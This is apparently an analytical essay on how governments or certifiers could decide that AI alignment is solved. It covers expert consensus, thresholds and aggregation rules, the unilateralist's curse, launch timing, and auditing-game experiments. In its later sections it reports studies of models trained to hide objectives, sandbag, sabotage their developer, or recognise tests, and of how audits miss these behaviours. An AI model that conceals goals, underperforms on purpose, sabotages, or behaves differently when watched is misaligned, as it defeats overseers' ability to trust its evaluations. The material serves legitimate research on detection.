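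The social calibration condition would also be difficult to meet. One researcher may take "alignment is solved" to mean the release claim, and another may take it to mean the method claim. If both agreed with the phrase in a survey, they would appear to have a consensus that didn't exist. Anyone measuring consensus would have to ask about each claim separately.

The choice of who counts as an expert could change the result. If 97% of 10,000 machine-learning researchers thought a new system was safe, but only 60% of 500 alignment researchers did, just over 95% of the combined group would agree, and the claim would pass Vickers's threshold. It would fall far below that threshold among the alignment researchers, who have studied the question most closely.

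There is a reasonable case for consulting either alignment researchers or AI researchers more broadly. Alignment researchers know the arguments and evidence better. But people who think the problem is easy or not real are unlikely to make a career of it, so the field may be too slow to accept a solution. People who think AI companies are reckless may likewise refuse to work for them, which would leave the staff with the best access more optimistic than other researchers. Surveys of AI researchers already find wide disagreement about the risks, and choosing different respondents would change the results.

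A certifier could get some evidence on r by asking researchers to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, then checking how often they were wrong together. If people at rival companies, universities and independent institutes kept making the same mistakes, the certifier should treat them as a few judges rather than many. This would be better than counting signatures, though it would not show how their errors would correlate on superintelligence.

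### Whether a conference could form the consensus

Somebody would have to organise all this. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that there was no proper mechanism for forming such a consensus. He was writing shortly before the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to lead the effort. More than 16,000 people from many countries and branches of the field attended in person in 2024, and he thinks policymakers would respect a consensus that AI scientists found convincing.

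His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors argue until they reach consensus instead of voting, and describe their uncertainty in standard terms where they can't agree. He suggests that NeurIPS start with trials that are easy to run. A standing working group could meet through the year, the conference could create a special track for papers that help build consensus, and organisers could hold public debates and survey researchers before and after the conference.

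Bommasani's examples are narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are valid and what measurements should decide which developers a law covers. He doesn't propose that NeurIPS certify alignment, but these questions are a sensible place to start, and a certifier would need good answers to both. Some of his colleagues think AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree about the risks may still agree on how to measure them.

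Independence is harder to secure. Bommasani acknowledges that many NeurIPS attendees come from industry, which is also represented in the conference's leadership and provides much of its funding. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But when a paper's reviewer has a conflict, the organiser can usually pick another. Most people with detailed knowledge of whether a frontier model is aligned may have a conflict, and excluding them would remove much of the expertise along with the bias.

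Seeking consensus can also lead a report to neglect extreme risks. Bommasani notes criticism that the climate panel's reports concentrate on expected outcomes, where authors can agree on numbers, and play down more extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A report on AI could therefore be accurate about everything its authors agreed on but include little about loss of control, the risk a certifier of superintelligence would most need to know about.

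Solomon studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health used to hold on medical questions, and argued that most were held at the wrong time. In her view, such a conference is premature when the evidence is too thin and redundant when the evidence is clear, so it helps only in the short period between. Other philosophers reply that these conferences can still answer practical questions that researchers don't ordinarily take up, and can explain the reasoning behind the answers. On the evidence so far, a conference to announce a consensus on alignment for superintelligence would be premature, but one to work out which evidence would change people's minds could be useful now.

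Beatty and Alfred Moore have suggested a more attainable goal than agreement on the claim itself. They want everyone in the community, including dissenters, to agree that the process was adequate and that its result can stand as the group's view. Miller does not dispute the logic or appeal of this goal, but says that whether it is realistic remains to be seen. In the case of alignment, a researcher who still believed the problem was unsolved would say publicly whether the majority had seen her evidence and answered her arguments. If she said they had, a government could give the majority's view more weight despite her disagreement.

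## Rules for deciding when experts still disagree

Experts may give a government different estimates of the risk even when it trusts how they reached them. To act on those estimates, the government must choose how to combine them and how much doubt to accept. Either choice can change the verdict without any new evidence about the AI.

### How much doubt to accept

No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the remaining doubt is small enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. People rightly want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists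 had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

Scientists could try to avoid these value judgments by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to someone else. Jeffrey (1956) defended a version of this view in which scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. That does not seem to follow, since people can offer a rough estimate without being sure of it.

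Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error also matter when scientists choose their methods, classify their data and interpret their results. Suppose an AI tester ran 300 trials, and one ended ambiguously while the other 299 were passes. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% if the tester counted the ambiguous trial as a pass and about 1.6% if the tester counted it as a failure. A tester who fears a false declaration of safety more than needless delay has a reason to count it as a failure. Officials who saw only the final figure would not know that the tester had made a value judgment.

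It still makes sense for experts to supply the probability and for accountable officials to decide how much risk to accept, provided that the experts publish how they handled the ambiguous cases. The officials' part can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that alignment is unsolved, L the cost of a false declaration and D the cost of needless delay. Declaring does harm only if alignment is unsolved, so its expected cost is pL. Withholding does harm only if alignment is solved, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Declaring is better when pL is less than (1 − p)D, which means that

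p < D / (D + L)

If a false declaration is 19 times as bad as needless delay, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The threshold is 1% if a false declaration is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Nobody can measure L or D for superintelligence, but the formula needs only their ratio. Using it also shows what people disagree about. Two officials who agree that p is 3% may still disagree about declaring safety, and more research on the AI would not settle the matter, because one thinks a false declaration is 19 times as bad as needless delay and the other thinks it is 99 times as bad.

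### Five estimates and five rules

Suppose a government sets the threshold at 5% and asks five experts for p. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 2% | Declare |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% | Declare |
| Majority vote | 3 to 2 in favour | Declare |
| Arithmetic mean | about 10.5% | Wait |
| Unanimity | 2 of 5 object | Wait |

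The government should choose the rule before it asks experts for their estimates. An official who saw the estimates first could pick a rule that gave the verdict she wanted.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert has the right view of the problem and nobody knows which one. Giving each expert a one-in-five chance of being right produces the 10.5%, and 8 points of that come from the most pessimistic expert. To get below 5% while treating the other four equally, the government would have to give the pessimist no more than about a 5% chance of being right. It would then need to be very confident that the pessimist is wrong, in a field with no satisfactory theory.

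Any member of the panel can keep the mean at 5% or more by answering 25%, whatever the others say. Members who want a declaration have less influence because nobody can answer less than zero. A developer who wanted a declaration would do better to keep the pessimist off the panel, since the other four estimates have a mean of only 3.15%.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. To find the geometric mean of the odds, the government multiplies the five experts' odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. If new evidence halves every expert's odds, it also halves the group's odds, so the experts get the same result whether they combine their estimates before or after seeing the evidence. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities doesn't have this property.

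However, the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain. If the most optimistic expert answered one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 2.3% to about 0.6%. An answer of zero would make the result zero, even if everyone else was worried. The pessimist could also exaggerate, and would push the result above 5% by answering 98%. A government that used this rule would need to limit how extreme the answers could be.

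Both kinds of average work best when the experts have seen mostly the same evidence. Suppose two experts start at even odds, and each then sees separate evidence that lowers her estimate of p to 10%. Someone with all the evidence would put p at about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81), but any average of the two estimates is 10%. Alignment researchers share most of their evidence and many of their methods, so averaging their estimates is probably more accurate than treating each opinion as separate evidence.

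The median is much harder to manipulate by exaggerating. The pessimist gains nothing by answering 99% instead of 40%, because the middle estimate is still 2%. For the same reason, the median can miss a real warning. If the two most worried experts found a serious flaw and both raised their estimates to 99%, the median would stay at 2% unless they persuaded someone else. The median also depends heavily on who chooses the panel. Replacing the expert who said 0.5% with one who said 15% would raise it from 2% to 10%.

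A majority vote gives the same verdict as the median if every expert uses the government's 5% threshold, but experts may use their own thresholds. If the expert who put p at 2% thought a false declaration was 99 times as bad as needless delay, her threshold would be 1%. She would vote against declaring, and the panel would vote three to two to wait. The government asked her only about the evidence, but her vote would also reflect her view of the stakes, so the government would learn more by asking for estimates instead of votes.

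Requiring unanimity amounts to using the highest risk estimate on the panel. That is sensible if a lone objector has most likely noticed something the others missed. But it gives every member a veto, including one who is stubborn, works for a rival company or thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence.

With this panel, the choice among these rules can matter only if a false declaration is between 1.5 and 49 times as bad as needless delay. If the ratio is below 1.5, the threshold is above 40% and every rule leads to a declaration. If the ratio is 49 or more, the threshold is 2% or lower and every rule leads to waiting. People who think that a false declaration could end in human extinction may well put the ratio above 49, so they would wait under any of these rules.

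### Weighting experts by their record

A panel could also give more weight to experts whose past estimates were good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for this. The organiser first asks the experts to estimate quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

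If the expert is well calibrated, about one true answer in twenty should fall below her low value, about one above her high value, and about nine in each of the two ranges between. Her calibration score falls as her results depart from this pattern. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, so she can't do well by making every range very wide. Her weight is the product of the two scores, but she gets no weight if her calibration is too poor.

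The method needs questions with known answers. Alignment has few that resemble the one a certifier must decide, and nobody has seen even one launch of a superintelligence. Suppose the experts' estimates referred to a long series of similar, independent launches. Ten launches without a catastrophe would favour an expert who put the risk of each at 0.1% over one who put it at 40% by more than 160 to 1. But it would take about 156 safe launches in a row to favour the 0.1% estimate over a 2% estimate by even 20 to 1.

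The organiser would have to use easier questions, such as how the next model will score on a safety test. The answers would help identify badly overconfident people, but they might not show who is right about superintelligence. A researcher who expects present methods to work until models become much smarter, and then to fail suddenly, will make much the same predictions about the next model as an optimist, so their scores will stay similar until it is too late to use them.

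Whoever writes the questions could also influence the verdict, because the questions can affect which experts the organiser drops. Dropping the expert who said 40% would lower the arithmetic mean to 3.15%, and the panel would declare alignment solved. Dropping the two most optimistic experts instead would raise the mean to about 17%. The organiser should therefore publish the questions and the scoring rule before anyone gives an estimate of p.

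### When any one developer can act

None of these rules will help if developers can ignore the panel. Suppose ten developers could each launch a superintelligence on the strength of their own declaration. If alignment is unsolved and each developer wrongly concludes that it is solved with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false declaration among N developers is

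1 − (1 − e)^N

If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 40%. To lower that chance to 5%, each developer would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone is well-meaning and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. For example, many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one was enough. The landowner Thomas Austin released some, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm.

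The 40% figure depends on the developers making mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 5%, so shared errors would lower the risk here even though they make a consensus less trustworthy. But developers compete for money and prestige, and each may fear that another will launch first. These pressures could raise every developer's error rate well above what honest misjudgment alone would produce.

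The same arithmetic applies to a developer who can choose among ten certifiers and needs the approval of only one. It also applies, in reverse, to vetoes. Suppose alignment is solved, but each member of a panel has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. A panel of five that required unanimity would block the declaration about 41% of the time, and a panel of twenty about 88%. Adding members to such a panel would make needless delay more likely, even though it might look like extra care.

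Developers could partly correct for the unilateralist's curse without speaking to one another. A developer's decision to launch makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to, so she should ask what she would believe if she knew she were the most optimistic. Careful bidders at auctions do something similar, because the winner is often the person who has overestimated the prize the most. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act whenever she estimates a project's value to be above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation above.

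That is a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people who could act alone should let the group decide, even if they still disagree. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, in California, produced guidelines the next year.

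A majority vote among those able to act would remove most of the bias in the simple model, but it would exclude people who are unable to act only because they judged the project dangerous and stopped working towards it. This would tilt the vote towards optimists. A vote among frontier developers would have this problem because it would exclude researchers who refuse to work for them.

The usual objection is that independent action has often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who say it is not clear that their principle would have improved history. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the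 curse may once have helped by offsetting too much deference. The objection is a good reason to protect an AI researcher who publishes a warning on her own judgment, since other people can check the warning before they act on it, but a much weaker reason to let a company launch a superintelligence on its own judgment.

### The case against too much caution

Drug regulators have to weigh the same two errors, since they can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. The usual standard in the United States allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what the figure would be if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to minimise the total expected harm to patients. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm from each error.

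For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, they found that the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best figure for cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6%. It also notes that medicine took its conventional standards from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than keeping a good drug from a dying patient.

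These percentages give the chance of approving a drug if it doesn't work, while p is the chance that alignment is unsolved given all the evidence, so they can't be used as thresholds for p. If half of all tested drugs work, and trials detect 80% of those, the 2.5% standard means that about 3% of approved drugs are ineffective. Still, a certifier who uses the same standard of proof for every system will be too strict with some and too lax with others.

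Regulators may also have a personal reason to be too strict. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from an American free-market group, argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while people who die for lack of a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator might face the same pressure, but a developer that certified its own system would be pushed toward leniency because it would profit from the release.

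The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that caution about superintelligence could itself be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would live another 1,400 years on average if it goes well, based on the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and die at once if it goes badly. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%.

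This is the D/(D + L) threshold with different stakes. Each person would lose 1,360 years if an aligned superintelligence were never launched, and 40 years if a misaligned one were launched. The threshold is therefore 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. A government that used 5% because it thought a false declaration was 19 times as bad as needless delay would disagree with the stakes in Bostrom's model, where needless delay is 34 times as bad as a false declaration.

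The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. The model also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40 years, though Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people, and a single figure for everyone doesn't show that conflict.

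The most important assumption is that only people already alive count. If future generations count too, L could be enormous and the threshold close to zero, because a catastrophe could prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom says he found in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. He sets the question aside in the new paper and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

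Some readers doubt that others will respect this caveat. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote the paper as general support for moving fast. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Their worry seems fair, but it doesn't address the point that lives are lost to delay. A government that cares about both present and future people should count those lives in D, even if it concludes that L is much larger.

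The gap between the two ways of counting is also a reason to be careful about who decides. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks. The head of an AI company could honestly report a low p and still launch too early because she hoped to live for centuries.

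### When waiting is worth its cost

Bostrom's 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but a certifier can usually wait and reassess. When he includes that option, the best choice depends on how fast safety research is lowering the risk. Under his basic assumptions, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least roughly two percentage points, though a smaller reduction is enough when the risk is very high.

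*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay before launch for many combinations of initial risk and research progress. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once when the risk starts at 5%, wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and wait more than nine years when it starts at 50%. If research does not reduce the risk, it is best to launch at once, or never to launch if the risk is too high.

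Waiting is also useful if it helps people learn whether alignment is solved, especially when they could not reverse a false declaration. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value," and the simple threshold leaves it out.

The certifier should sometimes wait even when p is below the 5% threshold for declaring safety. Suppose p is 4%, a false declaration would cause a loss of 19D, and a needless ten-year delay would cause a loss of D, or about 0.1D per year. Suppose also that by waiting a year she could run a new test that would catch misalignment half the time and never raise a false alarm. The expected loss from declaring now is 0.04 × 19D, or 0.76D. The test would halve that, saving 0.38D, while the year's delay would lose only about 0.1D, so she should wait.

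If the system passes the test, p falls to about 2%, and waiting another year is worthwhile if researchers have another new, equally good test. A second pass lowers p to about 1%. A third year would then lose slightly more than it saved, so she should declare rather than keep waiting.

This reasoning works only if each test can reveal something the earlier ones could not. Repeating a test that a misaligned model has learned to recognise would take time and provide little evidence. If nobody expects better tests, no option value remains, and the certifier has to go back to comparing p with the threshold.

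Bostrom also adds tests to his model, where a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, the tests lengthened the average delay from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shortened the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raised the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both scenarios, the best plan with tests was better overall than the best plan without them. He stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

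He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system but before they fully release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. That is plausible, but a dangerous system may do harm during testing, as some OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

A pause can also go wrong in ways that the simple calculation ignores. Developers in other countries may carry on. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent. Bostrom finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra safety work, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months allows a pause of only a few months, even if the tests need longer.

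Sometimes a certifier can reduce the harm a mistaken approval would do instead of waiting for p to fall. She could approve a system for a small number of closely watched users, provided the developer can withdraw it. If this reduced the harm from a mistake from 19D to 4D, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. The five experts' arithmetic mean of 10.5% would then allow approval, although the expert who said 40% would still object under a rule of unanimity. But this works only if people can withdraw the system, and a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop them.

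## Experiments on how well examiners detect misalignment

A certifier deciding whether to wait for one more test needs to know how often that test would catch a misaligned model. Nobody can measure this on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain which of them are misaligned. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask examiners who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

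### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known auditing game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues. They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automated system that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models can favor odd features in answers, and this model secretly included those features even when they made its answers worse, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong.

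Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model later that year in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), using the same three training stages. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases in its answers, and finally trained it not to admit this under questioning. The rebuilt model also exploited the few biases they had left out of the second stage as a check, so it seems to have learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

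*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts this failure with the success of a team that had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data.

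One failure among four teams is weak evidence about access, since that team may have been less skilled or unlucky. The replica adds some support. Sheshadri and colleagues got almost nothing from it with two methods of questioning that had drawn out information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model. Inside the replica, they found a pattern of activity that appeared when it was exploiting a bias, but they already knew what they were looking for and were unsure whether the pattern would have helped a team that didn't.

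Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each one could see. In spotting lies told by large language models, seeing one internal layer helped a lot and seeing more added little. Access mattered most for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one query as its response to another. They tested that only on small classifiers, but the result is important for a certifier who can't assume the developer is honest.

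Outside examiners of real models may get much less access than the successful teams had. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### Innocent models and open saboteurs

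Every model in Marks's game had a flaw, so the game showed whether examiners would miss a flaw but not how often they would report one in a model that had none. A certifier who often reported nonexistent flaws would cause needless delay.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could, which might lead a developer to think a dangerous model is harmless. One team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three had harmless oddities that might confuse an examiner. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and study their internal activity.

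The examiners classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, they got two right. Coin tosses would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the examiners were worse than chance, but it gives no sign that they were better. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, they were mostly right but also missed a sandbagging model.

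When the examiners trained a sandbagger on a single correct answer to the kind of question it was failing, its full ability returned. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been. It is still useful to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. It is harder to see how it would help with alignment, because it relies on tests with clear right answers.

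Examiners do much better when the model makes no effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on five versions of Claude. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to conceal it, and the other two were innocent. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the innocent models.

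On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but they disappeared when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. A certifier who saw only the summary could easily have approved the other two saboteurs.

This game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the innocent models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs would have stood out beside a released model. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, which is what worries people most about advanced AI. The result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's audit would catch a Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company, but it provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch one that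 carefully hid its sabotage.

### Automated auditors

Human examiners are expensive, and they can't usefully repeat a game because they know the answer after the first attempt. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run it often enough to measure a detection rate.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent the model from Marks's game and tools for searching its training data and examining its internal activity. The agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which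 attempts were right.

The researchers also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. These figures may be somewhat too high, at least for Marks's game, because the researchers had used that game while developing their agent.

AuditBench covers a much wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, using four combinations of training methods for each behaviour. Some models flattered users, some invented citations about AI safety, and some quietly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

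The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Success also depended heavily on how the audited models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A certifier examining a new model would not know which group it resembled.

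These rates affect how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor who never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance should fall to about 4.5% if the auditor catches 58% of flaws, but only to about 8% if it catches 22.2%.

Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best text-only tools. The agent often failed to use what it found, though, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the lesson from Marks's game. In one case, a tool detected internal signs of competitive programming problems, which pointed directly to the model's habit of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable examiner might get more from the same access.

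All of these experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether such results apply to behaviour that arises naturally. The experiments could overstate or understate how well examiners would detect such behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find because narrow training changes only a small part of the model. Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

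### Scoring alignment with other models

Developers also use automated auditing to measure how aligned a model is. They give an auditing model a scenario, such as one in which the target model faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditing model plays out the scenario and tries to get the target to misbehave. A third model reads the conversation and grades the target's behaviour. Developers repeat this over many scenarios to produce a score.

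In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike calls this the best measure of alignment available, though "very imperfect". He says it has helped Anthropic decide how to fix its models, and that the improvement it measured during 2025 matches other tests and users' impressions. It also improves on a fixed list of questions because an auditor can follow up a suspicious answer.

It is imperfect partly because its scores have no fixed meaning. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the scores depend on an arbitrary mix of scenarios, many designed to provoke bad behaviour. Developers can use them to show that a new model behaves better than the last one in the same scenarios, but a certifier needs to know whether the model behaves well enough, which the scores cannot show.

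The choice of scenarios also affects which flaws an auditor finds. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an open-source auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the agent spotted a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it spotted a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring.

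Leike worries most about later models. Today, people can still read the conversations and check whether the grader was right. Once they no longer understand what a model is doing, he expects that improving its score will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

### What a clean result is worth if the model knows

Evaluation awareness makes good scores harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers often look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down.

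Treutlein and colleagues trained several saboteur models. During the audit, someone in a scenario pressed one of them to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was real or a test. It then refused, as an aligned model should, so an examiner who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass.

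Leike is less worried that test awareness is inflating the scores of the models Anthropic has released. *Alignment is not solved* reports that the company found training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The final model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse, so this is evidence that the improvement was real. But it concerns one model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models. A model that mentions tests less often may also still notice some of them.

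The harm that test awareness does to an audit depends on which tests the model recognises, not only how many. If it recognised a random 20.6% of 2,100 test conversations, nearly 1,700 would still work as intended, and the audit would lose little. It would lose far more if the model recognised the conversations that offered a chance to do serious harm, because even a misaligned model might have no reason to misbehave in the rest.

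Awareness of being tested isn't in itself a sign of misalignment, since an aligned model could notice a test and behave as it always does. Such awareness also weakens evidence of good behavior more than evidence of bad behavior. A model that sabotages its developer in a test has at least shown that it can behave that way, although it might have thought the scenario was fictional and played along.

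Examiners might miss a flaw even without evaluation awareness, because nobody has thought of the right way to look for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives this as a reason stress tests of alignment usually provide no strong guarantees. It suggests giving testers unrealistic advantages, so that they are stronger than any attacker the system would really face. This is sensible, but a certifier would still have to judge whether the advantages were large enough.

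### AI as alignment researcher

AI may soon do much of the alignment research that a certifier would rely on. The plan of having each model help make its successor safe requires someone to estimate, at each step, the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage the research. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. For example, someone has to decide what a good score on an honesty test implies about situations that nobody can safely test.

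Someone also has to combine many findings that may share the same errors. Suppose a conclusion rests on five studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and fails only if all five are wrong. If their errors are independent, the conclusion has a one in 100,000 chance of failing. But if there is a 5% chance of a single flaw that would spoil all five, it has at least a 5% chance of failing. An assessment that assumed independence would then understate the risk by a factor of about 5,000, even if every study had reported its own uncertainty correctly.

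Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.
- AI may make mistakes that no human would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an AI researcher might give a test file a name that tells the model under examination what the test is for.
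- AI may propose solutions that depend on arguments people cannot follow.
- Copies of one model share the same weights and training, so they may all make the same mistake.

They add that AI could produce so much research that people would struggle to see how the errors were connected.

Examiners may not be able to correct their mistakes by trying again, as scientists usually do, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned model before anyone discovered the error.

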